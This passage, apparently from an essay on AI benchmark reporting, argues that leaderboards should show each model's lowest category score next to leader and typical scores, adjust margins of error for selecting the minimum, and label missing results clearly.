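A model's lowest category score can be misleading on its own, though, because that category may just be the hardest one. Mistral Large 4 scores 13 in science, far below GPT-6 Astra's calculated score of about 67. But most open-weight models score below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which makes up 60% of the category, so 13 could be good by comparison. Showing the leader's score and a typical score next to the lowest category would make this clear.

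A model's lowest category score is likely to be low partly by chance, because it is selected as the lowest of several. The margin of error should account for that selection. Otherwise, a leaderboard will show a weakest area for models that don't have one.

The fullest format would give the total and every category with margins of error, and let readers download the result for each question, as Burnell and colleagues wanted. Readers could then apply their own weights or regroup the questions by topic. Missing results need a clear label. Raschka sensibly marks a category as unavailable if any of its inputs is missing, but keeps a reported zero as a zero. The first line should show both the total and the lowest category, for readers who look no further.
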